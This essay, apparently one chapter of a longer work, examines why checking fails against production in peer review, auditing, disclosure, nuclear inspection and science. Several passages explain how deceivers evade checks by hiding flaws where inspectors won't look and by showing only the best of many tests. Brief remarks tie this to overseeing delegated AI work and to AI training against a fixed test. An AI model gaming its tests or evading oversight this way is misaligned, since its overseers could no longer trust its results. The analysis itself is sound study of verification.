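# Why checking fails: the shared structure of human domains where verification loses to production

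## What it means for checking to lose to production

Verification is the work of deciding whether a thing has the property its maker claims. An auditor decides whether a company's accounts give a true picture of its finances. A scientific journal's reviewers decide whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusions, and a testing laboratory decides whether a wall panel resists fire. Hardly anyone can inspect for themselves the banks, medicines and buildings they depend on, so people rely on professionals to do it. Yet flawed work regularly gets past those professionals, in fields that have little else in common.

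These failures seem to conflict with the common belief that checking is easier than making. Many everyday cases support that belief, since most people can tell a sturdy table from a wobbly one but couldn't build either. People also rely on it when they hand work to someone more skilled and expect to be able to judge the result. Two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, have argued over how far it holds for work delegated to AI systems.

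### The formal root of the belief

Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea. *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (Recht, 2026) explains it using two classes of yes-or-no question. P contains the questions a computer can answer efficiently, such as whether there is a path through a given maze. NP contains the questions for which a computer can efficiently check a yes when given a solution, such as whether a traveller's souvenirs will fit in a suitcase under the weight limit. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding a packing that works, but anyone can check a proposed packing by looking at it and weighing the suitcase.

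Every question in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether the reverse holds, so that every question with a quick check also has a quick solution. Most computer scientists expect that it does not. Recht points out that many problems in NP have resisted fifty years of searching for an efficient method. If the majority is right, some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, and people who have spent time with such problems tend to conclude that checking is easier in general.

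Wentworth objects to that last step in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so NP problems are not good evidence that checking is easier than finding in general. His counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

Another limit matters more for auditors and inspectors. Membership in NP guarantees a quick check of a yes answer but not of a no. Recht's example is whether a logical formula has exactly one solution. Two different solutions refute the claim, but confirming it means ruling out every other candidate, and no one knows a short way to do that in general. Many claims that checkers face in ordinary life are also easier to refute than to confirm. An auditor who signs off a set of accounts is saying that they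 contain no serious misstatement, which a single forged invoice refutes far more easily than a thousand genuine ones confirm it.

The belief that checking is easier than production has some basis. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes it precise for one task, where analysis means discovering true statements about a program and verification means checking statements that somebody else has proposed. People go wrong when they apply the belief to tasks for which nobody has shown a similar result.

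### Two primes and a stranger

Making a number by multiplication can be easier than finding its factors. *Factoring Is Probably Not NPC*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, recounts how the English economist William Stanley Jevons remarked in the 1870s that many operations are easy to do and hard to undo. He asked his readers which two numbers multiply to 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079, which are both prime. Jevons needed one multiplication to produce the number, but a reader trying one prime after another would have tested more than eight thousand before reaching the smaller factor.

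Suppose a stranger hands over a number and says it is the product of exactly two primes. Making such a number is easy because computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, so the stranger can pick two primes and multiply them. The recipient can use the same test to learn that the product is not prime, but the test doesn't show how many prime factors it has. Three primes near 2,050 also multiply to a number about the size of Jevons's, and the recipient couldn't tell by looking at it that it has three prime factors instead of two. The obvious way to find out is to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient method for that.

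A computer factors Jevons's number in an instant, but the numbers behind RSA, a widely used encryption system whose public keys contain the product of two large primes, are much harder to factor. In September 2026, Stephen Weis took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time to factor a single number of 896 binary digits, using software he had adapted with the AI model Claude, as Eisele (2026) describes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Keys in practical use have at least about 2,000 binary digits, according to Scientific American, and the difficulty climbs steeply with length. AI has somewhat narrowed the gap between the numbers that can be factored and the keys in use, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 digits and more remain secure. Rumours of a larger break in November 2026 turned out to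 concern a quantum algorithm for a different family of problems, as Aaronson (2026) explained in *Now It Can Be Told*. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, and Recht finds its difficulty odd.

Checking is much easier if the stranger also hands over the two factors, because the recipient only has to test each for primality and multiply them. Several replies to Wentworth make a version of this point, arguing that in the theory of NP, checking has always meant checking a claim together with its proof, and that a checker can reject any claim that arrives without one. They are right about the mathematics, but it doesn't settle whether the maker can supply such a proof, or will.

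With RSA, the maker has a good reason to refuse to reveal the factors, because the encryption depends on keeping them secret. But some cryptographic protocols require one party to convince another that a number is the product of two distinct primes (Auerbach and Poettering, 2018, *Hashing solutions instead of generating problems*). *Efficient Noninteractive Certification of RSA Moduli and Beyond* (Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to do this without revealing the factors.

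Two preliminary tests rule out repeated factors and powers of a single prime. The remaining test counts how many of a set of random numbers below the stranger's number N are remainders left when a square is divided by N. A quick calculation first discards about half of the set, which cannot be such remainders. Of the numbers left, half are remainders of squares if N has exactly two prime factors, and at most a quarter are if it has more. Finding the square roots is practical only for someone who knows the factors, so the maker computes and publishes the roots, and the checker squares each one and counts. At a standard level of security, the maker computes about 1,420 roots, once. The checker's share of this step takes about as much computation as a few ordinary RSA operations.

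Cryptographers require such a procedure to be complete, meaning that true claims pass, and sound, meaning that false claims cannot pass, or pass only with a known small probability, however cleverly the maker cheats. Goldberg and colleagues show how a simpler check can lack soundness. A search for small divisors would expose one kind of bad key, but an adversary who knows the search limit can choose divisors just above it.

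Makers have an advantage over checkers because they can choose what to work with. They can keep to numbers, programs or accounts that they understand because they built them, while checkers have to deal with whatever they are given.

### Terms, and three ways to lose

The stranger is a producer, the party that makes the work and wants it accepted. A producer can be a firm, a researcher, a manufacturer or an AI system. The checker, or verifier, must decide whether the work has the property the producer claims. The claim is the statement being tested, here that N has exactly two prime factors. Evidence is everything the checker consults, such as the work itself, a sample of it, a set of records or a list of square roots. A flaw is any way the work falls short of the claim, such as a third prime factor.

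A flaw is always relative to a claim. If a manufacturer claims only that a chair will bear a person's weight, a chair that does so but gives its owner a sore neck after a month has no flaw. Buyers usually care about more than the claim covers, and the properties that are easiest to check may not include the ones that matter most to them.

One organisation can also be both producer and checker. When a credit rating agency checks a bond, it produces a rating, which investors must decide whether to believe.

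Checking can lose to production by accuracy, which is to say that flawed work passes. Some of it always will, so the interesting quantity is how much. Suppose that a share q of the incoming work is flawed, that the check catches a share d of the flawed items (its detection rate), and that all sound work passes. The flawed share of what passes is then

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

If one item in ten is flawed and a checker catches half of the flawed items, about 5% of the accepted work is flawed. If four in ten are flawed, the same checker leaves 25% of the accepted work flawed. The detection rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a check is good enough. It can even mislead, since a checker who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

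Checking loses on effort when it takes more effort than production did. The recipient of a 2,000-digit binary number can lose this way without making a mistake, because the right answer exists but takes too much effort to find. The producer's effort is only what it takes to make something that looks acceptable, which can be far less than the genuine article requires. For example, inventing a patient's blood pressure takes less time than measuring it. When checking takes too much effort, a checker with a fixed budget will often examine less of the work, which turns a loss on effort into a loss on accuracy.

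The remaining way for checking to lose is to reach a verdict after the harm is done. The verdict may well be correct, and easy to reach by then. Eisele imagines a company that sends a confidential design to a manufacturing partner every Friday in an encrypted file. Anyone who saves the file today and obtains the key years later can read it. If the company discovers in the fifth year that its key was bad, it can protect the next design but not the ones it has already sent.

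### The cases

Each of the following fields supplies a case in which flawed work passed a check.

| Field | What passed | Who was checking |
|---|---|---|
| Journal review | Manuscripts with serious errors | Expert reviewers whom the editors chose |
| Company accounts | Financial statements that misstated the company's position | Outside audit firms |
| Medical trials | Reports of trials with fabricated data | Journal editors and reviewers |
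| Mineral samples | Crushed rock with gold added to it | Assay laboratories and consulting geologists |
| Building products | Materials more dangerous in a fire than their certificates implied | Test laboratories and certification bodies |
| Air monitoring | Air dirtier than the official record showed | Environmental agencies |
| Car emissions | Cars that polluted more on the road than in the test | Government regulators and test laboratories |
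| Plant pollution audits | Factories that broke emission limits | Private environmental auditors |
| Credit ratings | Securities riskier than their ratings implied | Rating agencies |
| Repair services | Repairs that the customer did not need or did not get | The customer |
| Doping | Athletes who had used banned substances | Anti-doping authorities and their laboratories |

The features that cases in such a table share do not necessarily explain why checking fails. Five features are the obvious candidates: a producer with a motive to deceive, evidence that the producer supplies, inspection by sample, a verifier who gains by passing the work, and a truth that comes out late. Any of them might be essential, meaning that the failure would not occur without it, or incidental, meaning that it often accompanies failure, and perhaps makes it worse, but does not cause it alone.

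We cannot tell these apart from a list of failures, most plainly because the list contains no successes. Suppose that clients pay their own auditors in all of a thousand audits, and that twenty of the audits miss a fraud. Someone who looked only at those twenty might conclude that payment by the client caused the failures, but clients also paid the auditors in the other 980. The full record gives no evidence for or against that conclusion, because it includes no audits in which someone else paid.

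The list also includes only failures whose flaws somebody eventually found. Every case is work that first passed and later proved bad, so the truth came out late in all of them, whether or not the delay had anything to do with why the check failed. The features tend to occur together, too. A firm that pays its checker usually also supplies the records, so such cases alone can't show which of the two caused the failure. Separating their effects requires cases that lack one feature but have the others, and cases where checking succeeded despite all of them.

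The stranger with the large number may have every motive to cheat and supplies all the evidence, yet a checker who follows Goldberg and colleagues' procedure still succeeds. So a motive to deceive and evidence supplied by the producer are not enough, even together, to defeat a check. They may still defeat one where no such procedure exists, as with a gold deposit or a company's books.

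## Honest errors, hidden flaws and flaws that survive by selection

Checkers miss a great deal even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and, over the course of the study, sent all three to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The errors were deliberate, but they can stand in for honest ones because the researchers wanted to measure the reviewers and gained nothing when a reviewer missed one.

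On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or about 29%. They did slightly better on the second paper (2.71) and the third (3.0). Reviewers also varied a good deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4, so some reviewers were probably much more skilled or careful than others.

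Training hardly helped. Schroter and colleagues had randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and they found only small effects. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) pooled ten trials, one of which, with 418 reviewers, measured how many errors reviewers caught. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers 2.7, so even the trained reviewers missed nearly two-thirds. According to ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, the benefit in the *BMJ*'s trial was no longer apparent six months after the training.

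An editor can send a paper to more than one reviewer. A single reviewer misses about 71.3% of the major errors. If reviewers' misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing an error doesn't affect whether the next one spots it, two reviewers together miss 0.713 × 0.713, or about 51%. Three would miss about 36%, and ten about 3%.

Real panels probably do worse than this, because some errors are harder to spot than others. The *BMJ*'s reviewers were best at noticing biased randomisation, in which something other than chance decides which patients get which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to do as well on errors that concern the context of a study. Suppose that half of the errors are catchable, that each reviewer has a 57% chance of spotting each of these, and that no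 reviewer ever spots the rest. One reviewer still finds about 29% of all errors on average. But three reviewers miss 8% of the catchable errors and all of the others, or 54% of the total instead of 36%, and adding more reviewers can't bring that figure below 50%.

Reviewers on a panel also tend to lack the same information. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that they seldom have access to the data or computer code behind a paper, and wouldn't realistically have time to check them anyway, so the whole panel is likely to miss a mistake in the code. If this is why panels miss errors, adding a reviewer with different skills should help more than adding another similar one. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found little evidence that training or checklists work, but in two trials, adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final manuscripts.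 Both trials took place at a single journal, so they are only weak evidence.

### Counting the errors nobody found

Comparing two reviewers' lists of errors can give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists estimating the number of fish in a lake. They net some fish, mark them, put them back and later net some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

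Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 errors in a paper and another finds 10, and that 6 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, so she seems to catch about half of what is there. Her 10 errors should then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. An editor can decide whether four is too many without knowing what they are.

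The method needs reviewers who work separately and errors that are about equally easy to find. When some errors are harder to find than others, the estimate is always too low, so the paper seems to have fewer errors than it does. If a paper has ten easy errors that each of two reviewers catches 80% of the time, and ten hard ones that each catches 20% of the time, each reviewer finds ten errors on average. About seven of them appear on both lists, and the formula gives roughly 15 errors instead of 20. With more reviewers, a statistician can often see the problem in the lists, because some errors appear on nearly all of them and many others on only one.

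Now suppose that the first paper also contains five flaws that its author has hidden well enough that neither reviewer finds any of them. The reviewers still find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 20. But the true number is 25, and nine flaws remain instead of four. Nothing on either list shows this, and a third reviewer who works in the same way will miss the same five flaws.

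The main difference between honest errors and hidden flaws is that people can estimate the number of honest errors from the ones they catch. Those are a fair sample, or at least one whose bias people can study. Hidden flaws are missing from the sample because somebody deliberately kept them out.

Like hidden flaws, honest errors can escape the count, because a slip in code that no reviewer sees adds nothing to anyone's list. But such slips don't change while people look for a better way to find them. An editor can obtain the code for fifty papers, have a programmer check it, and use the result to estimate the errors in the rest. Inserting errors, as Schroter and colleagues did, works for the same reason, since a reviewer who misses a planted slip would probably have missed a similar natural one.

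Neither approach applies to a producer who is trying to pass the check. A dishonest author can read that reviewers are good at noticing biased randomisation, and someone who invents a trial can write that the randomisation was sound. The 29% from the *BMJ* doesn't show how often reviewers would catch such a fabrication.

### What the fall of Arthur Andersen exposed

To count hidden flaws, therefore, somebody has to change the check in a way the producers did not foresee. This is hard to arrange for company accounts, where, as the economist Luigi Zingales puts it in Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught," but it happened by accident in 2001.

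Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, checked the accounts of about a fifth of all large listed companies in the United States, including the energy company Enron. The scandal over Enron's accounts brought Andersen down, and its other clients had to find new auditors. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treat this as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group and leaves a similar group more or less alone. Journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) had reason to search the former Andersen clients for the next Enron. The new auditors also wanted to reveal their predecessor's mistakes before those mistakes became theirs, according to the same economists' draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014).

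Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The starting date matters because the companies had decided whether to commit fraud under ordinary scrutiny, without knowing what was coming.

The calculation is short. Suppose that a share f of the companies in each group is committing fraud, and that ordinary scrutiny exposes a share d of the frauds. Among the other companies, the share caught is f × d. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, the share caught there is simply f. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown f:

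d = (share caught among other companies) / (share caught among former Andersen clients).

Dyck and colleagues did this for four measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities frauds that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements of accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Investor lawsuits over securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 52% |

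Their best estimate pools the auditor-exposed frauds with the restatements, since new auditors were well placed to uncover both. It implies that 33% of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This rate covers frauds exposed by anyone, not only by auditors. From 1998 to 2005, an average of 3.4% of large companies were at any time committing a securities fraud that somebody later caught. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, whether or not they were caught, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

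This rests on two assumptions. The first is that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse. Dyck and colleagues defend this carefully, since it may sound odd given Andersen's reputation. Andersen was convicted of obstruction of justice, not bad auditing, and a higher court unanimously overturned the conviction. The rate of known fraud among its clients had been ordinary, though that alone proves little, because a lax auditor would also have exposed less fraud. Better evidence comes from two scores that researchers compute from a company's published figures to flag likely manipulation. Andersen's clients scored no worse than other auditors' clients after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for industry and size.

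They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded. If Andersen's clients had been unusually crooked, or in unusually crooked businesses, more of them should still have been getting caught. The groups showed no real difference in restatements or enforcement releases. For lawsuits the ratio was 0.63, fairly close to the original 0.47. With only 53 cases, that ratio could easily be due to chance, but the lawsuit result is weaker evidence than the rest of the test.

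The other assumption is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. This is almost certainly false, as Dyck and colleagues accept. If some frauds still went undetected, ordinary detection catches fewer than one in three, and fraud is more common than the 10% estimate.

The estimate for auditor-exposed frauds is also more fragile than the estimate for restatements. Leaving out communication and transport companies raises the first from 29% to 59%, which is unsurprising with 21 cases. The second stays between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region Dyck and colleagues leave out.

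A more awkward problem is that "fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies settle these cases before a court can decide whether anyone intended to deceive. Restatements are even weaker evidence of intent. Dyck and colleagues removed clerical errors from theirs, but that still leaves honest misreadings of accounting rules, and their 2014 draft cites a study that classed 73.6% of another set of restatements as unintentional. The one-in-three figure therefore rests largely on a mixture of hidden flaws and honest errors in unknown proportions. The frauds that auditors exposed point to nearly the same rate, but there are few of them. It is fairly safe to say that most serious misreporting by large American companies in those years escaped ordinary scrutiny, but it is still unclear how much of it was intentional.

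### Where auditors draw the line

Auditors' own rules do separate fraud from error by intent. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) counts a misstatement as fraud if the action behind it was intentional and as error if it was not. The standard, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

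IAASB states that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error. People who commit fraud may forge documents, leave transactions out of the records or lie to the auditor. Senior managers are harder to catch than other employees because they can often alter the records directly or override the controls meant to stop their staff from doing the same.

Collusion makes fraud even harder to detect. If a company records a large sale, an auditor can ask the customer to confirm it. This is a useful check on honest mistakes, because the same mistake is unlikely to appear in the customer's books as well. But a customer who is in on the fraud will also confirm the sale. As with the two reviewers' lists, agreement between sources is useful evidence only if nobody arranged it. The IAASB warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive.

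The standard also warns that procedures effective against error may not be effective against fraud, and it requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability in what they test, when and how much. Unpredictability helps only when someone might otherwise hide a flaw where the auditor won't look. If everyone knows the auditor will check March invoices, a clerk's honest slip in one of them is no harder to find, but someone committing fraud could move a false invoice to April.

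The IAASB lists forgery among the reasons fraud is hard to detect, but it does not require auditors to carry out procedures designed specifically to find forged documents. Auditors must investigate when something in the ordinary course of the audit makes them suspicious, such as invoice numbers out of sequence or an unfamiliar logo, but a careful forger will try to avoid leaving such signs.

The IAASB also concedes that auditors may struggle to apply its own distinction to estimates in a company's accounts, such as how many customers will fail to pay. When an estimate proves too optimistic, it is hard to tell whether the managers were deceiving anyone or were merely hopeful.

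### Poor methods without any cheating

Flaws can collect where a check is weakest even if nobody hides them there. Suppose a batch of work contains 100 honest errors. An inspector has a 90% chance of catching each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones, so the inspection removes 50 errors on average. Of the 50 that survive, 45 are hard. A second inspection of the same sort would catch only about nine of the remaining 50, so the detection rate would fall from 50% to 18%.

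The effect can grow much larger if people copy whatever passed. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that this happens in research. Scientists who publish more are more likely to get jobs and train students, who take up their methods. If poor methods yield more publications, they will spread, even if every scientist is honestly trying to do good work.

Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to check that the argument works. It contains 100 laboratories, none of which ever cheats. They test new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power W, which is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is false is

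W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

so effort reduces false positives. But effort takes time, and in any given period a laboratory begins a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and never publish a negative one.

For a laboratory with a power of 0.8, which is where the simulation starts, these rules give the following results.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | Chance that a study is publishable | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are false |
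|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 12.5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 26% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 68% | 68 | 88% |

In a simulation of competing laboratories, the one that makes the least effort publishes more than eight times as much as the one that makes the most, and nearly nine in ten of its papers are wrong. In each period, one laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of the most successful laboratory in a random group of ten, with occasional small changes. Over a million periods, average effort falls and false findings come to make up most of the literature.

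Having laboratories repeat one another's work did not stop the decline in effort in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Effort still collapsed when the penalty for a failed replication was a hundred times as large as the reward for the original paper. When they fixed the share of replications at half of all studies, effort fell more slowly but kept falling. Unless other laboratories repeat every finding several times, some of those that cut corners will escape the penalty, and these will be the most productive of all.

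The simulation itself contained an honest error. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) describe how a programmer rebuilt it from the written description without looking at the original code. Most of the results matched, but one did not, because the original program had ignored each laboratory's own tendency to do replications and used the starting value throughout. With the mistake corrected, replication at first takes up nearly all research, because low-effort replications are an easy way to publish, and then declines. Effort still collapses, so the original conclusion stands. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple review of the code would have caught the mistake. Finding it took about as much work as writing the program again.

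A simulation shows only that something could happen. For evidence that it does, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a real but small effect. Power showed no sign of improving, although methodologists had been asking for more since 1962. This fits the argument that poor methods survive by selection, but it would also fit scientists knowingly running small studies because they are the quickest way to publish. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture of the two and say the available evidence can't settle the question.

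When Smaldino and McElreath let their simulated laboratories change their statistical power, the laboratories ended up with methods that gave a positive result for every hypothesis. No real laboratory could get away with that, and reviewers can measure some aspects of power, so Smaldino and McElreath next held power fixed. Effort then declined instead. Effort mainly affects the rate of false positives, which peer reviewers find notoriously difficult to assess. Quality therefore fell where reviewers could not see it, even though the simulated laboratories took no account of reviewers.

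### When the place of a flaw depends on the check

Selected flaws belong with hidden flaws rather than honest errors, at least for predicting what a check will miss, because both would have turned up elsewhere if the check had been different. A clerk who misreads a 7 as a 1 would have done so whatever the auditors planned to examine. But an executive who expects the auditors to visit the warehouse will inflate something other than the stock. Similarly, methods that produce false positives would have had much less of an advantage if journals had published negative results as readily as positive ones.

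Intent can make a flaw depend on the check, but the simulated laboratories show that this can also happen without intent. Intent is also not enough by itself. A builder who deliberately puts too little cement in every batch of concrete has done something worse than a builder with a faulty scale. But an inspector who drills a sample at random will find the weak concrete just as easily in either case, because neither builder has put it where the inspector won't drill.

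Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, raises a similar doubt on ethical grounds. He first separates fraud from poor design and analysis, but ends unsure that the distinction helps. He argues that scientists who keep using methods known to increase errors implicitly accept a higher chance of misleading their colleagues. That seems right about the consequences, but it goes too far if it means that intent makes no practical difference, because a person who intends to deceive can do things that selection can't.

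Above all, a deceiver can respond to a check before anyone has used it. Selection can favor flaws that escape a check only after the check has let some work through and stopped the rest, and this usually takes many rounds. A new kind of check will therefore tend to catch selected flaws the first time, even if the checker announces it well in advance, provided that nobody has time to adapt. But announcing a check may ruin it against a deceiver. Deceivers can also tamper with the evidence, by forging a document or bribing a customer, whereas a poor method that has spread by copying is usually described openly in a paper's methods section.

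The remedies also differ. Catching cheats will not stop selection in a field that has none, but changing which work people copy and reward would help. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) argue for such changes in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*. They also point out that the process needs only a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and a measure of success that poor work can satisfy. Many settings outside science meet these conditions, including the training of AI systems against a fixed test.

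Detection rates are easiest to measure for honest errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers caught 29% of a set of errors inserted by researchers who had nothing to gain if the reviewers missed them. To measure the rate for flaws that adapt to the check, an editor would have to pay people to try to get flaws past the reviewers, or wait for an accident like the one that happened to Andersen's clients.

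## When the checker sees only what the producer supplies

Auditors work largely from their clients' own records, and a journal editor learns about a medical trial from the people who ran it. Producers in this position can leave out whatever looks bad. But economists showed in 1981 that a checker can still learn everything from what the producer chooses to hand over, if nobody can fake the evidence and the checker knows that it exists.

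### How silence gives a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of apples. The seller knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a box, but the buyer can count them only after paying. The seller may give the exact number, say something vaguer such as "at least six", or say nothing. He can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples and can hold him to a guarantee.

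Suppose a seller says his box holds "at least six" items. A buyer who thinks about the seller's motives will conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer will conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. The buyer will pay only for the worst box that fits the seller's statement, so the seller does best to give the exact number, even when it is low.

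Grossman chose a hard case. His seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, so neither competition nor reputation keeps him honest. Even so, a law against lying is enough, and nobody has to force him to disclose anything.

The pressure to disclose spreads from the best cases down to the worst. Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show this with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 show employers their transcripts. Employers will expect a student who shows no transcript to have the average of the remaining group, which is 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by showing a transcript. Once they do, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too, and the average falls to about 2.2. This process, which economists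 call unravelling, continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, so the salesman's best response is to withhold nothing. Milgrom admits that this requires a lot of the buyer, who must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

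The argument also assumes that disclosure is no burden, but this matters much less than the other assumptions, since a small burden changes the result only a little. If showing a transcript is as bad for a student as losing 0.1 grade points, Smith's formula implies that only students below 2.2, a tenth of the total, stay silent.

### When there may be nothing to show

Unravelling requires the checker to be sure that the producer has evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business. One answer, as Smith explains it, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

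In the grades example, suppose some students have no transcript, perhaps because their university lost it, and can't prove this to an employer. Their grades are average, so they raise what employers expect of anyone who stays silent. Students with poor grades can then hide among them by withholding their transcripts. They do so up to the cutoff where a student's own average equals the average of the whole silent group. Solving for that cutoff gives these results.

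| Students with no transcript | Highest average that anyone hides | Share of existing transcripts that students hide |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 1% | 2.18 | 9% |
| 10% | 2.48 | 24% |
| 50% | 2.83 | 41% |

When a few students have no transcript to show, many others can get away with withholding theirs. If a tenth of students have no transcript, more than two-thirds of those who don't show one are hiding it, but an employer can't tell which.

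Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors checked the material at the declared sites. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors regularly visited. They learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the United Nations Security Council gave them much wider powers. Until then, they had little evidence of whether Iraq's declaration was complete. Checking the declared material couldn't settle this, because a country hiding a programme can submit the same declaration as a country without one.

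The agency's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to this. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the buildings on nuclear sites and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which can pick up traces of undeclared enriched uranium. But states can refuse the protocol, and a refusal is hard to interpret because a government may object to intrusive inspections without having a weapons programme.

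Medicine has tried to solve the same problem by asking researchers to register trials before they begin, so that later silence about the results looks suspicious. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined 209 trials submitted to the medical journal *Anaesthesia*. Researchers had registered 93% of them in advance, but the registration was adequate for only 79% of the primary outcomes (the main results a trial sets out to measure), 48% of the secondary outcomes and 5% of the analysis plans. Even when readers knew that a trial existed, they would seldom have known how many ways of analysing it the researchers had tried.

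### Showing the best of twenty tests

A producer who can run many tests and show only one can mislead a checker without faking anything. Suppose a product is useless, and a checker accepts any result so good that a useless product would achieve it only 5% of the time. Each test has a 95% chance of failing, so the chance that 20 independent tests all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The producer therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one genuine passing result to show.

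A checker who knows about the other 19 tests can correct for them by demanding a result that a useless product would achieve only about 0.26% of the time. The chance that a useless product achieves such a result at least once in 20 tests is again 5%. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves that a checker who knows about the selection can even learn more from the best results of a large batch than from the same number of results chosen at random.

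This happens, for example, when the errors in the tests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 20 such results is predictably high, but it varies only about half as much from batch to batch as a single result does. A checker who subtracts the expected exaggeration therefore gets a more precise measurement than a single result would give. The table compares a useless product with a useful one whose true benefit equals one standard deviation of the error in a single test.

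| What the checker sees | Chance that the useless product passes | Chance that the useful product passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test chosen at random | 5% | 26% |
| The best of 20, knowing that there were 20 | 5% | 52% |
| All 20 | 5% | 99.8% |
| The best of 20, believing that there was one | 64% | 99.8% |
| The best of 100, believing that there were 20 | 23% | 97% |

Selection doubles the useful product's chance of passing when the checker knows how many tests there were. Hiding the other 19 results still does harm, because a checker who saw all 20 would hardly ever reject the useful product. The benefit also depends on an accurate count. If the producer ran 100 tests and the checker allows for only 20, the useless product passes more than four times as often as intended.

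The effect of selection also depends on how the errors are distributed. According to Di Tillio and colleagues' 2018 draft, selection harms the checker if the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which very high results are more common than under a bell curve. But it can help a checker who doesn't suspect it and is strongly inclined to reject, because more good products then meet a standard that is too strict. In practice, people may not manage the correction. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment, based on an earlier version of this theory, in which participants playing researchers behaved much as predicted but those playing evaluators did not. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

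The trials that Bramley and colleagues studied show signs of selection. Results that just passed the usual 5% threshold were noticeably more common than results that just missed it. If researchers reported everything they tried, the frequency shouldn't drop suddenly at a threshold that has no medical meaning.

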